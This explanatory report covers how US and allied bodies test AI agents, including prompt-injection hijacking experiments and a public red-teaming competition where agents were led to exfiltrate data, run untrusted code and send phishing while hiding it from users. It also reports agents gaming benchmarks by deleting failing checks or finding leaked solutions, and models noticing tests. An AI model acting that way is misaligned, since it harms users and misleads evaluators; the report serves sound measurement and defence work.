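The Center published its first hijacking tests on January 17, 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the chat service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data containing an attack, which directs it to a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

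The agents ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the workspace tasks. When they tested the new attacks on tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although they weren't designed for them.

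Both measurements used the same model, so the first figure reflected the age of the attacks as much as the strength of the model. A buyer who saw only the 11% would have badly misjudged the risk.

The staff also spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding malicious tasks for three serious risks: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out a user's data in bulk, and emailing personalised phishing messages to the user's contacts. CAISI reports that it often got the agent to follow the malicious instructions for all three risks.

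A further experiment looked at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a multi-step scheme that ended in a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, but both the success rate and the potential damage varied widely between tasks, and the average doesn't account for differences in damage. When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average share of tasks on which an attack worked at least once rose to 80%.

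### A public competition against 13 models

The Center later joined an effort to collect attacks from the public, because a small team can think of only so many. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online arena where people compete for money to make AI systems misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its earlier challenge, which included cases where the attacker was the agent's user, such as a person who got a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. A competition in late 2025 focused on hijacking.

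In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making 271,588 attempts over three weeks to attack 13 models from nine companies. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools such as shopping or banking functions, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Four of the scenarios belonged to a pilot round, which the main results exclude.

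An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Software checked for the action in 39 of the 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an AI model also graded the final message from 0 to 10 against one to three criteria, and the attack passed if every score was above 7. Requiring concealment makes the test more realistic because few users read the log of everything an agent did.

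Participants made 8,648 successful attacks, with at least one against every model. The difference between the two extremes was large on every measure:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0.5% of about 12,000 | 8.5% of about 19,600 |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate when researchers reran 2,679 winning attacks | 2.5% | 45% |

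General ability didn't explain the difference between models. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation (r = −0.31) between attack success rates and scores on a hard science test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The researchers think a model's family and training matter more. Attacks also succeeded more often against agents using tools (4.8%) than against those operating a computer (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%).

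The researchers reran a selection of winning attacks against all 13 models and two more to find out whether an attack on one model would work on another. Attacks that had beaten strong models tended to beat weak ones too. The selection included 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time against Opus, to the nearest percent. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

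A strong model will therefore look almost invulnerable on a fixed test of known attacks if most of them were collected on weak models, where they are easiest to find. The selection of 2,679 attacks has this problem, since 344 were collected on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 on Opus. The transfer results are also somewhat inflated, because participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on the next.

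CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions complement fixed tests because human attackers keep adapting, especially to models that withstand well-known attacks. Gray Swan hosted the competition and wrote the paper, while CAISI contributed to the analysis method, commented on the scenarios and scoring, and received the full data.

Several companies whose models were tested also helped with the work. Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, and most successes depended on an automatic check of the agent's actions, so there was limited room for favouritism. The same ranking from a competition without developer involvement would still be reassuring.

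The conditions made attacks easier in some ways and harder in others. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while real attackers would often have to find this out or guess. The organisers also asked for the developers' extra filters to be switched off. But each attack had only one turn to work, whereas a real attacker might build up to the harmful action over several. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers reran the winning attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

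The 13 models are now old, but the competition has continued. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own new model, Gray Swan held five more rounds between the first quarter and August of 2026. The scenarios now involve irreversible harm, such as destroying data or making unintended payments.

### What an attack success rate means

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's set goal. Even a rate of 1% can matter, because an attacker may be able to try again easily. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows this chance for the lowest and highest rates in the competition, and for 1%, which lies between them.

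| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 92% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, an attacker would need 8 attempts for a better-than-even chance of success against the weakest model in the competition and 139 against the strongest. This difference could matter a great deal if the agent's operator notices and blocks repeated attacks, but it matters less if the attacker can send a thousand emails unnoticed.

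The same reasoning gives an upper bound on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, when a red team fails in all n attempts. The best estimate of p may be zero, but somewhat higher values also fit the evidence. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n straight failures would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

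A red team that fails 300 times in a row can therefore claim only that p is probably below 1%. But p could still be close to 1%, and at 1% an attacker with 250 attempts would have a 92% chance of getting through.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are neither. In the January 2025 results, the average success rate on the five malicious tasks rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, it would have risen to almost 100%. The most likely explanation is that some attacks hardly ever work on some tasks, even when repeated. As a hypothetical example, suppose p is 2% for half of an attacker's targets and zero for the rest. The average is 1%, but 250 attempts per target would succeed against only about half of the targets, rather than the 92% expected if p were 1% for every target.

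Learning has the opposite effect, because participants in the competition could see how an agent responded, change their text and try again. For several models, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a good strategy that people then reused. One discovery can make all later attempts more likely to succeed, so a test that stops just before it will make the agent look safer than it is.

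The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and one person supplied all 63 of the nearly identical attacks mentioned above. The competition therefore had fewer independent sources of ideas than the total of 271,588 attempts suggests. The researchers give the 4.82% success rate for tool-using agents a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%, which looks too narrow when a few dozen people accounted for most of the activity.

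For these reasons, a red team's failure to break a system is weak evidence that the system is safe, even though a single success proves that a weakness exists. The 3/n bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind by similar people, and an attacker may try something else. The strength of the evidence also depends on the team's expertise, time and access, which Practice 4.2 of NIST AI 800-1 advises developers to record.

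### When two rates can be compared

Buyers and regulators would like to use attack success rates to rank systems or to check whether a new safeguard has helped. These comparisons only work if the rates measure the same thing, and often they don't. Participants in the hijacking competition could make several attempts before submitting one for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Someone who compared one competition's 3.2% of attempts with another's 12.8% of submissions could conclude that the second set of models was four times as vulnerable, even if there was no difference.

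In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft found this kind of mismatch in published research on jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. In one paper, a new jailbreak had a success rate of 89% against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established rival. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and was counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful, while the rival generated only one response. A request with a 1% chance of working each time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better.

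The researchers also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent a Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests, 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should have to beat plain repetition before anyone calls it effective.

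Many of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests in the political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about safety.

Errors by the judge, whether a person or a program, can create differences that don't exist. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

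TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two systems can make one appear much safer than the other, even when both have a true attack success rate of 50%. If the judge recognises 90% of successes on the first system and counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 60%. If it recognises 76% of successes on the second and counts 16% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 46%. This can happen if, for example, one model declines in an unusual way that the judge mistakes for compliance.

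Small judging errors matter most when successful attacks are rare. If a judge wrongly counted one failed attack in 200 as a success, a model with a true attack success rate of 0.5% would appear to have a rate of about 1%. The hijacking competition was well protected against such errors because in nearly every scenario, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define precisely what they are measuring, compare only matching quantities, check that the test requests really are harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. By these standards, comparisons within the hijacking competition are fairly sound, since everyone attacked under the same rules with the same scoring. However, three models skipped the computer-use scenarios because they couldn't process images, and GPT-5.1 joined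 only for the last part. The competition's results can't usefully be compared with those of the Center's January 2025 tests, because the 81% in those tests came from the strongest attack a team had developed for one model, while the competition's 0.5% to 8.5% includes every failed attempt.

### Whether red-teaming is a kind of software testing

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical infrastructure, has argued that much of a standard method for AI red-teaming already exists. *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, defines the practice as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. It classifies red-teaming as part of AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and classifies that in turn as part of the software testing that engineers have done for more than four decades.

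Spring and Bawa answer three reasons for thinking that AI is different from other software. The first is that AI can endanger people, but ordinary software can too. In 1986, flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The fault was a race condition, in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such faults are hard to reproduce or trace to particular lines of code. The second reason is that AI must work reliably in unfamiliar situations, but so must the software in a car's automatic brakes. The third is that AI behaves unpredictably, so testers need many trials. They reply that conventional programs can also behave very differently after tiny changes. In 2021, a flaw in the web server NGINX meant that a small change to incoming data could give an attacker control of the machine.

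The first two replies are convincing. The third is weaker, because engineers can usually repair a flaw like the one in NGINX and then confirm that the same input no longer works. A hijacking attack has no single faulty line of code behind it, and many attacks in the competition failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. Spring and Bawa accept that AI needs different tools and some adaptation, but they worry that organisations will waste time and money on a parallel testing system and relearn lessons that software security engineers learned long ago.

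One argument against a single standard for red teaming is that the term covers work with different aims. Chouldechova and colleagues use it for adversarial testing, jailbreaking and related approaches, and note that some of this work isn't meant to measure anything. A red team may want one striking example to prove that a failure is possible, or it may be looking for problems that nobody has thought of. A fixed procedure with a fixed list of attacks would hinder such work. And where people disagree about what counts as harm, as they do about stereotyping, there may be no agreed definition of success for a standard to use.

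Official definitions of red-teaming differ. CISA defines it as testing by third parties, which excludes a company's tests of its own model. Biden's executive order and the January 2025 draft on misuse both allow in-house teams.

Recent government documents on the related subject of incident response show the same tension. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) builds explicitly on existing cybersecurity guidance. But MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes a NIST report warning that response plans built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. This suggests that more adaptation may be needed than Spring and Bawa expected, though it doesn't refute CISA's view of testing.

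The practices also separate hijacking from an agent's own misbehaviour. The definition of "control incidents" used by NIST, NSA and CISA excludes anything an attacker directed the agent to do. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by a planted instruction therefore count as instructed. A company that logs only control incidents could miss the attacks that the competition tested, unless its ordinary cybersecurity process picks them up.

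CISA and the Microsoft researchers disagree less than they seem to. CISA is right that testers can share a routine of agreeing on the scope, keeping records, fixing what they find and testing again. The Microsoft researchers' recommendations could be part of that routine whenever the aim is to produce a number. But nobody can standardise the search for a new attack, and that search raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%.

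### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The Center, by then called CAISI, launched a broader effort on February 17, 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: supporting industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encouraging open-source protocols that let agents work together, and advancing research on agent security and identity. The stated worry is as much commercial as protective, since companies may hesitate to use agents that they don't trust or that can't connect to other systems.

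The announcement contained a promise of guidelines in the coming months, but not the guidelines themselves. It listed ways of gathering advice, including a request for information that CAISI had published in the Federal Register (2026) in January and a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do. The request was meant to inform CAISI's guidelines and its methods for measuring agent security. Listening sessions on barriers to adoption in particular industries were to begin in April. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, a set of slides from that month, describes the American approach to international standards as "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary".

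The concept paper drew more than 600 responses and led to ten design principles, which Booth and colleagues published on October 27 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, people should step in when the stakes are high, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. Its permissions should not be determined by its own judgment.

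These principles fit the competition's results well. At least one attack succeeded against each model, and Dziemian and colleagues concluded that developers need defences in the surrounding system as well as better training. For example, an agent without permission to send files to strangers can't send them, however persuasive a planted instruction is. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of the principles.

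NIST is also working on shared terms for describing attacks. On November 9, 2026, it released a draft by Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which classifies attacks by when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until December 18. Shared terms would help testers explain what their attackers knew and were trying to do, which readers need to know before comparing success rates.

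## The practices for benchmark evaluations and their statistics

A red team's results depend on its members, so another team may not be able to reproduce them. Benchmarks are easier to repeat because the tasks are fixed and the scoring is automatic. They also suit organisations that are short of time, money or experts. But the people who run a benchmark still make many decisions, so two careful evaluators can report different scores for the same model.

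On January 30, 2026, CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It contains nine voluntary practices in three stages: choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff at AI developers, organisations that deploy AI and outside evaluators, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

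NIST took comments on its January draft until March 31 and had probably not published a final version by the summer. In July 2026, *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, still cited the draft. It is unconfirmed whether NIST has finished the text since then.

### Choosing what to measure

Under Practice 1.1, evaluators write down the purpose of a test before they pick a benchmark. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), CAISI wants this statement to cover how the results will be used and which capability, or construct, the test should measure. A construct is an abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. In the CAISI blog post *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman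 warn that people often claim a model can reason mathematically when the benchmark measured only its accuracy on maths problems.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) draws on psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, and separates criteria, which a test can measure directly, from constructs, which have to be inferred. Suppose a city office wants a model to answer residents' questions about building permits. The share of last year's questions that the model answers correctly is a criterion. To claim that the model understands the permit rules, which is a construct, the office would also need some reason to think that the model hadn't just learned to recognise familiar wording.

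Practice 1.2 covers the choice of benchmark. Evaluators record what each candidate measures and whether it measures the target directly or only by proxy. The International Network suggests manually reviewing some of the questions and checking that leading models haven't saturated the benchmark, meaning that they all score too high for it to distinguish them. It also recommends comparing scores with a baseline, such as human performance, because a score of 10% is close to expert level if experts get 12%.

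CAISI acknowledges in the draft that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Smith reports that they work best when tasks are structured, have answers that software can verify and don't change much over time. They work less well when quality is a matter of opinion, when the subject keeps changing, or when the result depends on how people work with the model. The International Network adds that the decision to automate can distort a test, because evaluators tend to test whatever a machine can score. In the permit office, software can easily check whether an answer cites the right form, but not whether a worried homeowner could follow the explanation.

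In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups argue that the most important decisions come at this first stage. The alliance had tried out the draft on language models that recommend homes to buyers, looking for racial bias and steering (directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race). A benchmark with no questions that could reveal steering will not detect it, however well the evaluator runs the test.

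The groups are right about this, but NIST is unlikely to grant some of what they want. They asked it to make tests for discrimination mandatory in areas such as housing and lending, which voluntary guidance can't do, and the AI Action Plan's instructions on diversity, equity and inclusion conflict with that request. Missing questions about discrimination are a gap in coverage, but the letter treats them as a form of benchmark contamination, which usually means that a model saw the test during training. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't close the gap.

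### Running the test

Practice 2.1 covers the protocol: which questions to include, how to word the prompts, which tools to give the model and how to score its answers. CAISI offers several principles for these decisions, including comparability between models, external validity (how far the results apply to real use), cost control and performance optimisation (the draft's term for elicitation).

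The principles can conflict. Giving every model identical prompts can be unfair, because some models respond badly to wording that suits others. The International Network recommends that evaluators score every model in the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Someone testing for dangerous capabilities under NIST AI 800-1 would therefore tune the prompts for each model, but the permit office would learn more from prompts like the ones residents write.

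Models usually score higher when they spend more effort on reasoning, which also costs more. Agents also need limits on time, money and the amount of text they can process, and a rule for when to stop. Readers need these details because an agent with an hour for each task may do much better than the same agent with ten minutes. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a group that wants independent certification of AI agents, calls the draft's treatment of agents "thorough and timely".

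The other practices in this stage cover writing the code, tracking the runs and debugging. The International Network's version of this advice is to start with small runs, keep complete logs and record which company hosted the model. Two hosts can offer models with the same name but different capabilities, for example because one has compressed the weights to save memory. Comparing early results with the developer's published scores can reveal a degraded copy.

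Some errors only show up when people read the transcripts. In its housing test, the alliance found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. It also worried that the AI model it used as a judge might be withdrawn, which would break the test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. These keys marked correct solutions as wrong, so agents that solved the tasks and said they were confident looked overconfident. Almost every agent's confidence predicted its success better when the analysis included only tasks with verified answers.

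### Cheating and leaked questions

An agent can also get a high score without doing the task. CAISI published a write-up of this problem in December 2025, which includes lessons from its own experience, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. The International Network refers evaluators to CAISI's work for details and lists the main forms of the problem: models have searched for benchmark answers online, found solution files left in the test environment, and disabled or deleted checks that their code was failing.

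Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and the grader counts the repair as successful if no checks fail. The agent can pass by deleting the failing check, which leaves the program broken. The score is then wrong whether or not the agent "knows" that this is cheating.

Evaluators can turn off internet access, isolate the test environment and use another AI model to scan the transcripts for suspicious behaviour. Smith notes that CAISI treats the decision to allow internet access as particularly consequential because access can contaminate the results. But many agents have internet access in real use, so a test without it may be less realistic. AI scanners make mistakes, and the International Network tells evaluators to compare a sample of the scanners' findings with human judgments.

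Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators can report the cases where a model's output mentions this, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it. The network describes measuring this unspoken awareness as an open research question.

Public benchmarks are particularly at risk of contamination from training data, because developers can easily collect the questions along with the rest of the internet. One solution is to keep the questions private. NIST took this approach in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have not seen.

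MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes two ways to take part. Organisations with expertise in a field can submit original data and tasks, and NIST tells them how leading models perform. Developers can submit models, and NIST tells them how those models compare with others on the same measures. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are for models that handle both images and text.

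Because the test data is secret, outsiders can't look for ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, as the Princeton researchers did with τ-bench, and a developer with a low score may have no way to dispute it. AITE will therefore depend heavily on how well NIST and the data providers check their own material. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* connects the launch with reports that OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Withholding test data makes it harder for a model to memorise answers but doesn't stop an agent from escaping its test environment.

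The Center's work with outside companies follows the same approach. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. Scale AI released the benchmark in October 2026 but withheld the questions because, according to its head of policy, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. About 30 leading models averaged roughly 50%, and the best reached about 67%. The questions have both legitimate and harmful uses, and models usually answered even when they recognised this, so a high score is not necessarily desirable.

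### These questions or all questions like them

In the draft's third stage, evaluators analyse the results, share the details and make only claims that the evidence supports. Smith reports that CAISI wants evaluators to report scores with a standard error or confidence interval. The correct error or interval depends on what the score is meant to describe, and NIST published a separate report on this question in February 2026.

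*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. The same average can estimate both, but the uncertainty differs.

In a made-up example, a benchmark has 200 questions. A model always solves 100 of them and solves each of the others with probability 0.4, so its accuracy is (100 × 1 + 100 × 0.4)/200, or 70%. The evaluators run every question ten times.

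If evaluators care only about these 200 questions, the only uncertainty comes from random variation between runs. If a model solves a question with probability p, the variance of a single run is p(1 − p), which is 0 for the questions it always solves and 0.24 for the others. The average is 0.12. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 0.012, and averaging over 200 questions reduces it to 0.012/200. The standard error is the square root of that, about 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points.

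If the evaluators want to estimate the model's accuracy on all similar questions, they also have to allow for luck in the choice of these 200. Another 200 might include 90 or 110 that the model always solves. The model's chance of success on each question is 0.3 above or below the average of 0.7, so the variance between questions is 0.3², or 0.09. Adding the 0.012 from the runs gives 0.102. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives about 0.023, a standard error of 2.3 points.

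A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. It is about 68.5% to 71.5% for these questions and about 65.6% to 74.4% for the wider population. The table shows how other test designs would change the standard errors, in percentage points.

| Test design | These questions | All similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 run each | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 200 questions, 10 runs each | 0.8 | 2.3 |
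| 200 questions, unlimited runs | 0 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 questions, 1 run each | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Repeating the same 200 questions soon stops improving an estimate of generalised accuracy, because the extra runs only add information about those questions. With a budget of 2,000 runs, evaluators would get a much better estimate from 2,000 different questions, if they could write that many.

Evaluators often use a simpler method, dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. With one run per question, this gives a standard error of 3.2 points in the example, which is right for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows the same pattern in real results from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult biology, physics and chemistry questions.

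The choice between benchmark and generalised accuracy can also change whether one model appears better than another. Suppose a second model, with a similar pattern of results, scores 73% on the 200 questions. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.4 times that of one score. It is about 1.1 points on these questions, so a three-point gap is unlikely to be luck, but about 3.2 points for the wider population of questions, so the gap could easily be luck. Both models answer the same questions in practice, and if they tend to get the same ones wrong, a paired comparison would be more precise because some of the luck cancels out. But NIST warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalised accuracy.

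The International Network advises evaluators not to tune prompts on the questions they use for the final score, since the prompts may suit those questions unusually well. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the score. Using fewer questions for the score makes it less precise. With 50 of the 200 questions left for the final test, the standard error for generalised accuracy doubles to 4.5 points. The network says that this split is only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more, so a small benchmark may need a different split or no tuning at all.

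A standard error for generalised accuracy still doesn't account for every difference between a benchmark and the world. The calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, but people usually write benchmark questions deliberately, often to make them hard. The permit office couldn't use the interval from GPQA-Diamond to predict how well a model would answer residents' questions, however many runs the evaluators did.

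### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues also propose a more elaborate way to estimate accuracy, the generalised linear mixed model. It uses the odds of success, which are p/(1 − p). A model that solves a question 80% of the time has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, but the logarithm of the odds can take any value, which makes it convenient for adding effects together. In a simple version,

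log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question.

Evaluators treat the question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero and use the results to estimate the curve's width. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it combines these random effects with fixed ones, such as the ability of each AI model.

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. The chance is 50% on a question one unit harder, where the log-odds are 0, and 88% on one that is one unit easier. Generalised accuracy is the average chance across the distribution of question difficulties. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, it is about 65%, because very hard questions lower the average more than very easy ones can raise it.

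The equation is the same as the simplest form of item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who may have taken different questions. Students take the place of AI models. Fuller versions of the theory also measure discrimination, which is how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies ability and discrimination to language models in this way. Future Ethics notes that the technique is well established in education and biostatistics, but NIST says that AI evaluators don't commonly use it.

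The report's tests covered 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. It also estimated the difficulty of each question. Chemistry was the hardest subject for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. Different questions may be hard for people and for AI models, or the labels may be wrong even for people.

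The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether logical arguments were valid, but their results varied in different ways. On the table task, the models tended to get the same result each time they answered a given question, while performance varied more from question to question. On the logic task, repeated runs of the same question were less consistent. Extra runs would therefore improve the estimate more on the logic task, and extra questions would help more on the table task.

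The narrower intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions. The made-up example with 200 questions breaks the assumption that the questions' log-odds follow a bell curve, because half of its questions have a success probability of 1, which gives infinite log-odds, and the rest form a separate cluster. The simple equation also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for every AI model. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark of ethical decisions in simulated disasters, relaxed this assumption by letting each question's difficulty vary between models. NIST says that evaluators can check some of the assumptions and may find faults in a benchmark when they do. Evaluators without the expertise for these checks would be safer with the simple average and its wider interval.

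### Whether accuracy is enough

Researchers at Princeton University think buyers also need to know whether they can rely on a model, which even a well-measured accuracy score leaves out. They divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means that an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness means that it copes with changes such as a reworded request. Predictability means that it can identify when it is likely to fail, and safety concerns how much damage its failures do.

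The researchers measured aspects of agents' reliability with twelve metrics, testing 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when someone rephrased the request. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks, and the results don't cover models released in 2026.

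Three hypothetical models illustrate the objection. Each answers each of 200 questions ten times, with an accuracy of 70%. The standard errors are again in percentage points.

| Chance of success | Standard error, these questions | Standard error, all similar questions | Questions solved ten times out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on 140 questions, 0% on 60 | 0 | 3.2 | 140 |
| 100% on 100 questions, 40% on 100 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 100 |
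| 70% on all 200 questions | 1.0 | 1.0 | About 6 |

The permit office could work with the model in the top row by finding out which questions it can't answer and sending those to staff. The model in the bottom row might fail on any question, so the office couldn't do this with it. Yet the bottom model has the smallest standard error for generalised accuracy. A narrow confidence interval means the evaluators know the average well, but it doesn't make the model more dependable.

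NIST published the mixed model about six weeks before the Princeton University researchers sent their comment. The model can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, but only if evaluators run questions more than once. According to the comment, NIST AI 800-2 treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers used five runs per task and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Their case is strong for any agent that will act without supervision.

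Even five or ten runs can't directly show how an agent will do over months of work. An agent that succeeds at a task 95% of the time has a 60% chance of succeeding in all ten test runs. An evaluator who took that result at face value would expect it never to fail, but its chance of succeeding 60 times in a row is about 5%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reduces this kind of error by first estimating how success rates are spread across tasks. With ten runs per task, the average error in the estimated chance of 60 straight successes fell from about 12 percentage points to 5. The simpler calculation did better on two of the three datasets when evaluators predicted no more repetitions than they had run.

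Evaluators can also include robustness in their statistical analysis. CAISI warns in the draft that the analysis may not account for variation in prompt format and suggests sensitivity analyses, but the Princeton researchers want evaluators to vary the wording systematically. Evaluators can analyze the results with mixed models, which *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used to compare answers to the same prompts under different conditions, such as with and without web search.

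Assessing predictability and safety requires other evidence, because a list of right and wrong answers doesn't show an agent's confidence or the damage its mistakes cause. A refund sent to the wrong customer and a reply in the wrong format each count as one failure. The draft describes two emerging practices that would help: measuring worst-case behaviour and releasing transcripts. The Princeton researchers used an AI auditor to read τ-bench transcripts and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models.

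The researchers go too far when they call reliability independent of capability. A model that succeeds 99% of the time can't be very inconsistent, because it rarely fails. Reliability also matters less for some tests. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon shouldn't be reassured by its inconsistency, since the person can try again. CAISI says the draft focuses on capabilities, which makes the omission easier to understand. But it also wrote the document for organisations that deploy AI, and they need to know how often a system will fail.

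### Tests for a particular organisation

NIST's next draft, NIST AI 200-2, leaves more of these choices to the organisation doing the testing. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft on August 7 and invited comments until October 6. The draft covers many kinds of AI, including older statistical systems, language models and agents.

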